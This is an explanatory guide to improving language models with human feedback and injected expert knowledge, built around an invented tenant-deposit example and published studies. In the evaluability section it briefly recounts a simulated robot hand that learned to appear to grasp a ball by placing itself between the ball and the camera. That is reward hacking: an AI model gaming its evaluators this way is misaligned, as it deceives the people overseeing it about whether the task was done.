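# Improving language models with human feedback and expert knowledge

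## Where human knowledge enters a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After developers train it on very large collections of writing, it can draft letters, answer questions and summarise documents on almost any subject. Its writing is usually fluent but can be wrong, and a general model often lacks what practitioners in a particular field know. People can judge what the model writes, and developers can use those judgements to improve it. Specialists can also supply the missing facts, procedures and standards.

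In an invented example, a charity advises tenants, many of whom write because their landlord has not returned their deposit. Its housing lawyers want a language model to draft the replies, which a caseworker will check and send. The law in this example is also invented. It requires a landlord to return a deposit within 14 days of the end of the tenancy, but if the tenant has kept a key, the 14 days begin only when the landlord has the key back. The charity's website gives the 14-day rule but not the exception. The lawyers learned the exception at tribunal hearings and nobody has written it down, so no model can have learned it from published text. The lawyers are the charity's domain experts, meaning people with trained or practised competence in the field where the model works.

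### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and the loop continues until the program picks a token that marks the end. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap* (2023), describe the model as a probability distribution over outputs y given an input x. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

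P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The program can look for the most likely sequence, or it can sample, which means drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. Suppose a draft has reached the words "Your landlord must return the deposit within", and the model gives "14" a probability of 0.6, "30" a probability of 0.3 and everything else 0.1 (invented numbers). Sampling then puts a wrong period into four drafts out of ten. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a draft containing "30" will probably go on to calculate a date from it. Always taking the most likely token would put "14" in every draft. It would not correct the mistake about the key, because the most likely continuation there is wrong and every draft would repeat it.

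Free-form generation is this procedure with no fixed structure, template or list of permitted answers to limit it.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers adjust them so that the model assigns as high a probability as possible to the text of an enormous corpus, most of it from the internet. The model learns grammar, general knowledge and a good deal of published specialist knowledge this way. But scraped text contains noise, social biases and errors, as Fernandes and colleagues point out, so a model can match the corpus closely and still write things that are false or useless.

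Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand good replies to tenants. It shifts the model's weights towards a particular task, tone or body of knowledge. Developers of current assistants usually add reinforcement learning. In this step, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

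The context, x in the formula, is the text the model receives when it answers, including instructions, documents and the user's question. A caseworker who pastes the key exception above a tenant's letter changes the probabilities for that one reply but not the model's weights, so she has to paste it again the next time.

### Feedback and injected knowledge

Human feedback is any judgement, correction, comment or edit by a person on a model's output that someone then uses to change the system. Fernandes and colleagues formalise it as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns feedback. In the simplest version, a person marks a single output as good or bad, and the function returns 1 for good or 0 for bad. Because the function needs at least one output, people can give feedback only after the model has written something.

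Expert knowledge injection has no such requirement. It means adding a domain expert's facts, procedures or standards to a language model system's context, weights, reward or output rules. A lawyer could write down the key exception before the charity had chosen a model.

This difference in timing determines which mistakes each method can correct. Feedback can correct only those that appear in drafts somebody reads. If no tenant with a missing key writes in during the charity's trial, no lawyer corrects the date or passes on the exception. Injection depends on the lawyers thinking of the exception unprompted, and people are not especially good at listing what they know. The International Organization for Standardization's design standard ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), treats this as normal in building interactive systems. According to the standard, many needs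 emerge only during development, as people respond to possible solutions, and evaluation with users helps to catch requirements that are "hidden or difficult to specify explicitly".

A single correction can supply both feedback and expert knowledge. Suppose a lawyer reviewing a model's draft reply for a charity crosses out a deadline and writes "she still had a key". The correction is feedback on that draft, and her reason is expert knowledge that the charity can add to the model's instructions for every later reply.

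### The four places

Feedback and injected knowledge can each act on a language model system in four places.

| Place | What changes | What the charity might do there |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model receives for one answer | Put the written exception before the tenant's letter |
| Weights | The model's own numbers, and so its behaviour on every later input | Fine-tune the model on replies that the lawyers have corrected |
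| Reward | The score that training pushes the model to raise | Score a draft higher if it takes a missing key into account |
| Form of the answer | The range of outputs the system can produce | Require a field for the date on which the landlord got the last key back |

The reward affects the model only when a training algorithm uses it to change the weights. It is still a separate place for knowledge to enter because experts contribute to it differently. Fine-tuning on examples requires good replies for the model to imitate, while training on a reward requires a standard for telling good replies from bad ones, which the charity's lawyers may find easier to provide.

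Most named techniques in this field belong to one of the four. Retrieval-augmented generation (searching a document collection and placing passages in the context) and skills (written procedures that an AI agent loads when a task needs them) work through the context. Preference training makes the answers that people preferred more probable, and rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, can supply a reward. Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break a required format.

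*Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) surveys only the first two places, which it divides into four routes. Retrieving information when the model answers requires no training, and the information is easy to update, but retrieval slows the answer and depends heavily on finding the right passage. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation at the start but adds none per answer. The knowledge is then fixed, and the model may lose some of its earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Adapters, which are small trainable modules added without changing the original weights, take less computation to train but are sensitive to the quality of the training data. The last route is careful wording of the prompt, which, according to the survey, mainly activates knowledge the model already has.

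That last point holds for rephrasing a question but is too strict for a prompt that states a fact, because a sentence about keys in the charity's instructions adds information the weights do not contain. For a small organisation, the routes differ most in how easy they are to update. If the invented law changed from 14 days to 21, the charity could correct its instructions in a minute, whereas a model fine-tuned on the old period would need new examples and another round of training.

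### The earlier attempt: expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to build specialists' knowledge into software by writing it out as rules. An expert system held a large set of if-then statements drawn from people who did the job, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied them to each case. One of the best known was XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to work out which components a customer's computer needed. DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the task. By 1986, according to the lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year.

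The approach could work, but the system was hard to maintain. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reported that the system had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but DEC's staff were finding it increasingly hard to change, and the company had developed a new rule language, RIME, for writing a successor. Part of the trouble is that rules of this kind interact. Each rule fires when the facts in a shared working memory match its conditions, and it may alter those facts, so editing one rule can change when others apply.

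Expert systems had other problems besides maintenance. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists persistent difficulties in collecting knowledge, representing it and converting it into algorithms, though he grants that the systems were interpretable. In his view, today's language models generalise broadly, which the older systems did poorly, but are weak in robustness and interpretability. He concludes that generative AI should draw on both data and human knowledge. This is more a proposal for research than a finding, but the charity's case shows its appeal. An expert system containing the 14-day rule and the key exception would get the date right for every tenant whose details someone had typed in correctly, but it could not read a tenant's letter. A language model can read the letter, but the charity still has to get the exception into the system and keep it up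 to date.

### Human-centred AI

Much of the work on bringing people's judgement into AI is called "human-centred AI". *Defining Human-Centered AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2023) reviewed 109 publications on it and traced the term back to 1999. About two-thirds of the publications did not define the term. The most common definition among the rest was that of Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland.

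Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats human control and automation as two separate dimensions and argues that designers should often aim high on both. He was arguing against a ten-level scale from 1978 that runs from full human control to full automation, so that more automation always means less control. People who use a camera or a lift appreciate the automation and still think of themselves as operating the device. As a warning, he cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automated flight-control system out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it.

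His standard for a good system is "reliable, safe and trustworthy", and accuracy tests don't measure most of what he includes under those words. Reliability includes audit trails for reviewing failures and near misses, and testing for bias. Safety depends on managers who invite staff to report problems, and trustworthiness depends on independent oversight. He puts legal advice in his middle category of applications, where mistakes can do real harm but a person may have time to reflect on a recommendation or ask a colleague. The charity's caseworker can do this if the draft gives her something she can check.

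The "human-centred" half of the name comes from an older design tradition, set out in ISO 9241-210. In 2025, ISO confirmed that the 2019 edition was still current. The standard covers interactive systems in general, and its central measure is usability, which it defines as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness includes the accuracy with which *users* achieve their goals, so a model's score on a law exam is only indirect evidence of it. The charity would need to find out how often caseworkers using the model send tenants a correct and complete reply, how long that takes them, and whether the people involved are satisfied with it. Those people include the tenants, because ISO counts people who use a system's output as users. ISO also prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred"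 because the term covers others whom the system affects, such as a landlord who receives an unjustified demand.

### Controllability, evaluability and fit to need

ISO distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. A system can pass verification and fail validation if the specification left something out. A long, fluent answer from a language model can also take an expert longer to check than to write.

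*Controllability* is how reliably people can make the output meet a requirement they set. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI*, observe that text prompts are convenient but often cannot express a user's intention clearly. They add that users need enough controls to steer the result, but that too many overwhelm them.

*Evaluability* is how easily and reliably people can tell whether an output is right. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, warn that checking complex behaviour can be slow or infeasible for people. They also describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp a ball, with rewards based on the approval of people watching through a camera. The hand learned to move between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to grasp the ball.

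*Fit to need* means that a system improves the result its users care about, in the setting where they use it. Chen and colleagues illustrate how this differs from ability with two products that were similarly able to generate code. OpenAI's Codex was a bare model, whereas GitHub's Copilot worked inside the editor programmers already had open and let them choose between a one-line and a longer completion.

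A draft can do well by one standard and badly by another. Suppose a woman's tenancy ended on 1 March, and her landlord got the spare key back on 10 March. She writes to the charity on 18 March about getting her deposit back and mentions the key in passing. The charity has told the model to use plain English, stay under 100 words and give the deadline as a date. The draft reads: "Your landlord had to return your deposit by 15 March. That date has passed, so you can now demand the full amount in writing."

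The draft follows all three instructions, so it passes on controllability, although the charity would need many more drafts to learn how reliably the model follows instructions. How easy the draft is to evaluate depends on the reader. A volunteer using the website's rule adds 14 days to 1 March, gets the same date and wrongly approves the reply within seconds. A lawyer who notices the key will catch the error, but a lawyer would then have to spend time on every letter. The draft doesn't help the tenant, because her landlord has until 24 March and can rightly refuse the demand.

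Correcting the date might not be enough for her either. If she needs a letter to sign and post, she would still have to write it even after getting an accurate paragraph about the deadline.

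## Getting experts' knowledge into words

The charity's lawyers could have explained the key exception, but nobody had asked them about it. Much of what they know is harder to explain because it is tacit knowledge, which is what an expert can do or recognise but has not put into words. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who introduced the idea, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a lawyer may sense that a tenant's letter leaves something out but be unable to say which words made her think so.

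The builders of expert systems ran into this problem early, and *BC Protocol* (2026) lists three of the methods they used. In a structured interview, the expert answers preset questions about how she decides. In a think-aloud session, she talks while doing the task. In the critical decision method, she goes back through a past decision made under pressure. All three were meant to produce if-then rules for an inference engine, whereas language models, according to *BC Protocol*, need reasoning in ordinary language. That makes the knowledge easier to collect, since nobody has to turn a lawyer's explanation into code. The explanation still has to be precise, because nobody can calculate a date from an instruction like "Allow longer if the tenant kept a key."

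### Interviewing experts about real cases

These methods now belong to a family called cognitive task analysis, which studies how skilled people think while they work. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques and expert review* also includes observation and interviews that use probe questions to help the expert remember. *Expert Mind* (2026), a design for preserving expertise in the energy sector, combines think-aloud sessions with structured interviews to fill a collection that a language model can search. A small organisation can do something similar in five steps.

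The first step is to choose real cases. If someone asks the charity's lawyers for their rules on deposits, they will probably recite the law. Old letters give them real cases to decide. The charity should include both routine and difficult letters, and set some aside for a test at the end.

A lawyer then answers each letter as she normally would, saying what she is looking at and what she thinks of it, while a colleague records her. The colleague interrupts as little as possible, because a question mid-task can lead her to give a tidy justification instead of her actual reasoning.

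Afterwards, the colleague goes back over each decision and asks what would have changed it. For example, would the deadline move if the tenant had posted the key, or had returned one key and kept another? *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy meet surgeon information needs?* reports interviews with surgeons about operations to remove part of a kidney. The interviewers used a standard set of probes for each step of the operation, with an extra prompt about anomalies, and went through a list of decisions that might come up. Such a list can bring out knowledge that none of the chosen cases required.

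The fourth step is to write each decision as a rule, with when it applies, its exceptions and an example. Finally, someone who was not at the interviews applies the rules to the letters that the charity put aside. The lawyer answers the same letters without seeing the results. If she gives a different date, either the rule is incomplete or she has made a mistake.

### Steps that experts no longer notice

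People tend not to mention the parts of a job that practice has made automatic. According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, medical experts who describe a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70% of the decisions needed to complete it. The article attributes these omissions to the mostly unconscious knowledge that experts gain from experience. It also cites an assessment of teaching by surgeons, who described 22% more steps on average when interviewers prompted them. The two figures come from different research and count different things, but a 22% gain would not make up for an omission rate near 70%, so interviews help but still miss a lot.

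Experts often leave out ordinary steps when they explain how they work. An expert may well remember an unusual exception because it once led her to make a mistake, but forget to mention a check she makes on every file because it no longer feels like a decision. A rule written from her account can therefore handle unusual cases but fail on common ones.

Suppose the lawyers write down the 14-day rule and the key exception, and a volunteer tries them on a batch of routine letters (again, all invented). Many of the dates she works out are too early, because tenants tend to give the day they moved out, which may be a week or two before the tenancy ended. The lawyers always take the end date from the tenancy agreement, but none of them thought to mention it. The volunteer uncovered this step by following the instructions literally, as a language model might. Asking the lawyers more questions about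 unusual cases would not have revealed it.

### Inferring knowledge from what experts do

If experts can't fully explain their decisions, a model might work out the explanation from the decisions themselves. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on maths tutoring, using 700 real exchanges with children in grades one to five that Wang and colleagues collected for a 2024 study. Each exchange ends with a pupil's mistake and comes with two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert.

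Wang's team had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step framework. The tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it, picking from a list of options at each step. Cho and colleagues used this framework as the human benchmark. For comparison, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe how expert maths teachers think. They gave it no exchanges in one version, 320 in another, and the same 320 in a third, where it had to produce exactly three steps.

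They tested each guide in two ways. GPT-4o used it to answer the mistakes in 122 new exchanges, then graded its own answers from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. And 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring each wrote replies to five mistakes, most of them after reading one of the guides. The researchers measured how far these replies scored below the experts' on usefulness and caring.

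| Guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.843 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Written by GPT-4o without exchanges | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Written by GPT-4o from 320 exchanges, three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| Written by GPT-4o from 320 exchanges, any number of steps | 0.716 | −0.088 |

The guide that GPT-4o wrote from the exchanges with no limit on steps beat the experts' framework in both tests, by 0.246 points for the model's replies and 0.517 points for the novices' replies. Both differences were statistically significant. Novices who read the guide scored about the same as the experts.

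The researchers also replaced this guide with general teaching advice from two university web pages, neither of which was about maths. The model's overall scores with the guide were not significantly different from its scores with either page (p = 1.00 and p = 0.608). Its replies scored higher on usefulness with the guide, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, but higher on caring with one of the pages. When the researchers repeated the test with a guide drawn from 420 exchanges, the model scored higher overall with the guide than with either page, again because of usefulness.

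This result undercuts the paper's title. The guide's advantage over the experts' framework was mainly in caring, where general advice did as well as the guide or better. Its advantage over general advice was in usefulness, where it was not significantly better than the experts' framework in either test. So in the main results, the guide did not clearly beat both on any criterion. The guide also includes advice that is sound for teaching almost anything, with two of its eight steps telling the tutor to acknowledge the pupil's effort and to finish with encouragement. The experts' framework mentions encouragement only as one option in a long list, so some of the difference may come from how the two present their advice.

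The scores are also an imperfect measure of expertise. Judging by the reported differences, the expert tutors' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote with no guidance. When eight experienced tutors checked the grading on 40 replies, their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 means the same order) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The main results also held with newer models from other companies, but with an older, weaker model the experts' framework did better. The researchers did not measure whether pupils learned more.

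The study does support using a model to draft guidance from records of expert work, especially about tone. The charity could do this with its lawyers' old replies. Given enough of them, a model might detect that the lawyers always open by acknowledging the tenant's situation. It could infer the missing-key exception only if some of those replies involved a missing key.

### Turning edits into readable notes

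An expert's edits show what she would change in a model's draft, which her old replies don't. *Context-Mediated Domain Adaptation in Multi-Agent Sensemaking Systems* (Wolter, Haag and colleagues, 2026) describes Seedentia, a research system that keeps both the model's original text and the expert's final version. A language model compares the two and writes up to three short notes on what the changes suggest about the field. It is instructed to ignore minor rewording, avoid repeating existing notes and sort each new one under terminology, method or conceptual depth. The system links every note to the edit it came from and adds the accumulated notes to the context for later drafts, without changing the model's weights.

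Five researchers in visualization literacy, the study of how people read charts, used Seedentia one after another. For each of three papers, the system proposed three research questions, which the participant rated from 1 to 5 and then edited. The edits produced 46 notes, and the system drafted each participant's questions using the notes from all earlier participants. The first participant gave the unedited questions an average rating of 2.89, the fourth 4.11 and the fifth 3.56.

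The study had five participants and no comparison group, so the ratings can't show that the notes improved anything, as Wolter and colleagues acknowledge. The fourth participant may simply have rated more generously. Editing also didn't decline steadily, since the third participant made the most changes despite starting with 22 notes already in the system.

The notes themselves are more informative. In one case, a participant widened a question to include help for "low-vision users", and the system recorded that accessibility matters when designing charts, which is a reasonable lesson. Another participant deleted the word "granularity", and the system recorded that experts in the field prefer concise and direct language. That may be true, but the participant may also have just disliked the word. People rarely explain their edits, so the model has to infer the reason, and a wrong inference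 then affects everyone's drafts.

Because the notes are plain text, an expert could read them and delete the bad ones, although the prototype's users mostly couldn't see what it had stored. Developers can also use edits to train a model's weights, but nobody can read through weights and delete the bad ones.

The writing assistant KnowPilot (Xi, Nie and colleagues, 2026) saves both a user's edits and instructions such as "Make this section more objective", together with the text before and after, so some of the user's reasons are kept. In a test across 24 fields, a language model scored KnowPilot's articles close to those of Co-Storm, another writing system, which took about three times as long. An ordinary chatbot was about as fast as KnowPilot and scored slightly lower on most measures. Xi and colleagues didn't test KnowPilot without its stored experience, so we don't know how much the saved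 corrections helped. They also point out that a new user has no corrections for the system to draw on.

### Using disagreement between models to choose the questions

Experts usually have little time, and interviews and edits can use it up on points that were already clear. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for the unclear points by giving several models the same written instructions. If the models interpret an instruction differently, its wording may be unclear.

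Their instructions were a labelling guide, which tells annotators how to sort what maths tutors say into 29 teaching moves or "none". Two experts had written an early version and spent six months improving it. The researchers went back to the early version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new utterances. They measured disagreement on each utterance with a formula based on entropy:

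D = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ n

Here n is the number of models, p is the share of models that choose a particular label, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. With six models, D is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. A five-to-one split gives about 0.25, and an even split between two labels gives about 0.39.

The two experts then helped revise the guide in three ways. They checked and edited revisions that a model had proposed. They answered a model's questions about labels, without seeing the utterances that had prompted the questions. They also labelled 120 contested utterances, giving a reason for each label, without seeing what the models had chosen. After the questions and the labelling, a model rewrote the guide using the experts' answers, labels and reasons. The researchers tested every version on 4,032 other utterances for which the experts had agreed on a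 label.

| Version of the guide | Match with experts' labels | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% | Not reported separately |
| Model revises it alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts check the model's revisions | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answer questions | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts label contested cases and give reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours for the whole project |

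Having experts check the model's proposals achieved almost nothing. The model could not predict which side of an unclear boundary the experts would choose, and editing its guesses was evidently a poor way to convey their choices. Having experts decide real cases and explain their decisions worked best. The improvement was greatest on the ten labels the models disagreed on most, where weighted F1, a score that penalizes both missed and wrongly applied labels, rose from 0.295 to 0.568.

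The hours in the table understate the expert time behind the new methods. Both experts had finished their six months on the project, so the three hours drew on what they had learned in the other 300. They also did the labelling last, after two rounds of thinking about the guide. Some of the labelling exercise's lead over the questions may come from how much of the guide the model could rewrite. Answers to questions raised the match to 58.0% when the model could change 12 entries and to 60.5% when it could change 25, while the labelling exercise changed 24. This was a single project with two experts, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other work.

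The experts found the questions the most demanding of the three tasks, but also gave them the highest score for raising distinctions they had not considered. The questions could therefore be useful early on, when a guide is still rough.

Disagreement between models can't reveal a gap that they all share. If six models received the charity's published 14-day rule and the letter about the spare key, all six might answer 15 March. Their agreement would suggest that the instructions were clear, so no lawyer would see the letter.

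### From one correction to a written rule

In the charity's case, a lawyer did see it. She changed the draft's deadline from 15 March to 24 March, 14 days after the landlord got the spare key back, and wrote "she still had a key" in the margin. What follows is invented, and so is the law.

Without her note, a model comparing the two versions might infer that landlords get 23 days from the end of the tenancy, or that the charity prefers to give them extra time. Either rule would produce wrong dates for tenants who had returned their keys. The note rules out both but leaves other questions open, so a colleague asks her the kinds of question that He and colleagues had their model generate.

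What must be true for the exception to apply? The tenant must still have had a key to the property when the tenancy ended, and any key counts. What looks similar but doesn't count? If the tenant left her keys in the flat on the last day and the landlord collected them that day, the normal rule applies. What if the tenant returned two keys on different days? The lawyer counts from the later day. If a key is in the post, the lawyer waits until it arrives. If the letter doesn't mention keys, she asks the tenant about them before giving any date. She had never thought of this step as part of the rule.

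The colleague adds the step that the volunteer's trial exposed and writes:

*Take the end date from the tenancy agreement, not from the day the tenant moved out. The landlord must return the deposit within 14 days of that date. Exception: if the tenant still had any key on the end date, count the 14 days from the day the landlord received the last key. If you do not know when the landlord received the keys, ask before giving a deadline.*

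The rule gives 24 March for the original letter, but this proves little because it was written to give that date. The colleague then tries it on 30 old letters that were not used in the interviews, and it matches the lawyer's date in 28. In the other two, the tenant had returned her own keys but a flatmate on the same agreement had kept one, and the lawyer had counted from the flatmate's key without mentioning it. The colleague changes "the tenant" to "any tenant on the agreement" in the exception. Because those two letters have now shaped the rule, the next test needs unused letters.

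## Collecting human judgements of a model's answers

Once the charity's model has the rule about keys in its instructions, it can start drafting replies, and somebody has to judge them. A lawyer could accept or reject each draft, or explain what is wrong with it. More detailed feedback lets the charity learn more from each draft, but the lawyer will get through fewer of them.

### What each form of feedback tells the trainer

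A lawyer could respond in six ways to the draft that gave 15 March, instead of the correct date of 24 March, as the deadline for a tenant who still had a spare key. In the table, the trainer is whoever uses the lawyer's response to change the system.

| Form | What the lawyer does | What the trainer learns | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Rejects the draft | Something is wrong | Checking the draft |
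| Rating | Gives it 2 out of 5 | Roughly how bad it is, on her own scale | Checking it and settling on a number |
| Choice between two answers | Prefers another draft that asks about keys | Which draft is better, though both may be poor | Checking two drafts |
| Marked error | Highlights "15 March" | Where the mistake is | Finding the mistake |
| Correction | Changes the date to 24 March | What this draft should have contained | Working out the right answer |
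| Free comment | Writes "she still had a key" | Why the draft is wrong, which may apply to other letters | Putting the reason into words |

A yes/no judgement carries at most one bit of information, and a rating on a five-point scale at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Feedback reaches these limits only if every response is equally common. If the lawyers accept nine drafts out of ten, a verdict carries on average only −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and most of that comes from the rejections. A comment can carry far more, but someone has to interpret it before a training algorithm can use it.

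The detailed forms may take an expert less extra time than one would expect from the table. To reject this draft for the right reason, the lawyer has to notice the key and count 14 days from its return. By then she knows the correct date, and typing it takes a few seconds. A yes/no button would save her almost no time and would not record the date. The button saves more time when a draft is clearly bad but hard to fix, such as a letter that is muddled throughout.

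Asking people to choose between two answers works well for qualities that are hard to score, such as tone. But if both answers give the same wrong date, a lawyer comparing them still has to pick one, and whoever trains the model can't tell that she would have rejected both. Adding a "both wrong" option would fix this.

### What makes feedback good

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers on how people teach AI systems and draws from them seven qualities of good feedback. Two of these are *expressiveness*, which is how fully a person can communicate what she means, and *ease*, which is how little time and effort it takes her. They often conflict. For example, a comment box lets the lawyer say anything, but she has to think about what to write.

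*Definiteness* depends on how clearly the system captures her judgement, including how sure she was. If she rejects one draft because the date is certainly wrong and another because something seems off, the rejections look identical unless she can also record her confidence. *Context independence* is how consistently a judgement means the same thing in different circumstances. A draft she rates 3 out of 5 after several terrible ones might get a 2 after several good ones. A choice between two drafts is less vulnerable to this because each draft is a reference point for the other.

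The other qualities matter most for training. *Precision* means the same person would give the same judgement if asked again. *Unbiasedness* means their judgements don't lean consistently in one direction. *Informativeness* is how much the judgements add to what the model has already learned. For example, correcting the same misplaced comma for the hundredth time adds very little, even if the correction is precise and unbiased.

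Metz and colleagues expect choices and rankings to be the most consistent forms of feedback, because the person only has to compare answers she can see. They expect corrections to vary more, since she has to imagine a better answer, and answers written from scratch to vary most. These expectations come from the literature, not from measurements. The charity could test them on its own lawyers by mixing some old drafts into their work a month later and counting how many verdicts change.

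Repeating a judgement exposes inconsistency but not bias. The survey reports that people tend to give more positive than negative ratings and favour answers that are long or sound expert. If a confident three-paragraph letter impresses every reviewer, more reviews will make the charity more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Four forms of feedback compared

A 2026 experiment provides some evidence on the burden and benefit of collecting feedback, though it used descriptions of video, which are much simpler than professional text. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Florida, recruited 149 people for *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*. They analysed the feedback of 136 and excluded the other 13, whose feedback fell below a minimum quality.

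Each participant had 30 minutes to review up to 100 short clips, each paired with a one-sentence description. Half of the descriptions were correct, and the rest contained mistakes such as "bags of books" where the person was carrying paper towels. Each participant used one method throughout: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing freely. The comparison did not include ratings or choices between two answers.

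The researchers divided each description into parts, such as the person, the action and the object, and scored most feedback by the share of parts it handled correctly. A yes/no answer could score only 0 or 1, but a correction or free text could score above 1 by adding accurate detail. The researchers then compared time and quality on the descriptions that contained mistakes.

Yes/no answers were fastest, followed by marking errors. Correcting and free text took longest and did not differ significantly from each other. Free text had the highest average quality, partly because the scoring rule rewarded additions, while the other three methods did not differ significantly. But in the last quarter of the half-hour session, free text fell below marking and correcting in quality, and participants were also writing faster. They were mostly young adults earning extra credit, so lawyers who care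 about the result might keep up their standards for longer.

The team then used each kind of feedback to train two vision-language models, which process video or images as well as text. The models had to determine whether a description matched its clip.

| Feedback used in training | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes/no | 80% | 65% |
| Marked errors | 80% | 57% |
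| Corrections | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

The ranking is plausible, but the test used only ten clips, so small gaps between methods mean little. The 40% baseline is worse than tossing a coin, which makes every kind of feedback look more valuable. The models' prompt also included the person's feedback next to the description, so a model could do well by reading that the person had answered "no", without learning much about video.

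The researchers also tested whether a language model could add the missing detail afterwards. They used it to rewrite the yes/no answers, the marked errors and the corrections as full sentences, then retrained the video models. Rewriting the corrections raised accuracy from 84% to 85% in one video model and from 68% to 82% in the other. Rewriting the yes/no answers lowered it from 80% to 78% and from 65% to 26%, and rewriting the marked errors also lowered it in both models. Those two kinds of feedback indicated that a description was wrong but not what the clip showed, so the language model made something up.

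If the same holds for letters, the charity can't collect thousands of quick rejections and expect a model to supply the reasons later. Corrections look like the best default. Their quality fell less than that of free text as the session went on, and once rewritten they worked about as well for training the models. The lawyer should also have an optional box for her reason, because nobody could learn about the key from "24 March" alone.

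### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Before using a lawyer's verdicts to change the system, the charity should check whether another lawyer would agree with them. For example, two lawyers could independently judge the same 100 drafts.

| | Second lawyer accepts | Second lawyer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer accepts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First lawyer rejects | 10 | 15 | 25 |
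| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 drafts, so their observed agreement is 0.75. That sounds respectable, but two people who accept most drafts will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two raters that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the lawyers would agree if each kept her own acceptance rate but gave her verdicts at random. The first accepts 75% of drafts and the second 70%, so both would accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of them and both would reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.60. The lawyers actually agreed on 0.75 of the drafts, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, meaning that they achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

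A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same. If each lawyer rejected five of the 100 drafts, with no overlap, they would agree on 90, but chance agreement would be 0.905 and kappa about −0.05. The charity should therefore keep the full table as well as kappa. Neither shows whether the lawyers are right, because they could agree by making the same mistakes.

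### Users, paid raters or experts

Users know things that nobody else does, such as whether a letter was clear or whether the landlord paid. Their feedback costs little to collect because they are using the system anyway. But pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is optional, and Metz and colleagues point out that such votes tend to reflect very good or very bad experiences. Users also can't report mistakes they don't notice. If a tenant is told that her deposit was due by 15 March and the date is wrong, she may still rate the answer highly because she doesn't know the correct date.

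Paid raters judge whatever the trainer sends them, which avoids self-selection. Whether they can replace an expert depends on the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid German speakers to label comments on political parties' TikTok videos. The raters had to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. Six passed a qualifying test, and their labels cost about eight US cents each. At least three raters labelled each comment in the evaluation set, and an expert later relabelled 120 of those comments without seeing the raters' labels.

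The raters' majority verdict matched the expert's on 106 of the 120 comments (88.3%), with a kappa of 0.73. The expert's average kappa with individual raters was lower, at 0.65, so voting improved agreement. Raters differed a good deal in strictness, and a majority vote reduces the effect of such differences. Over the whole project, one rater labelled 37% of comments as hostile and another under 18%.

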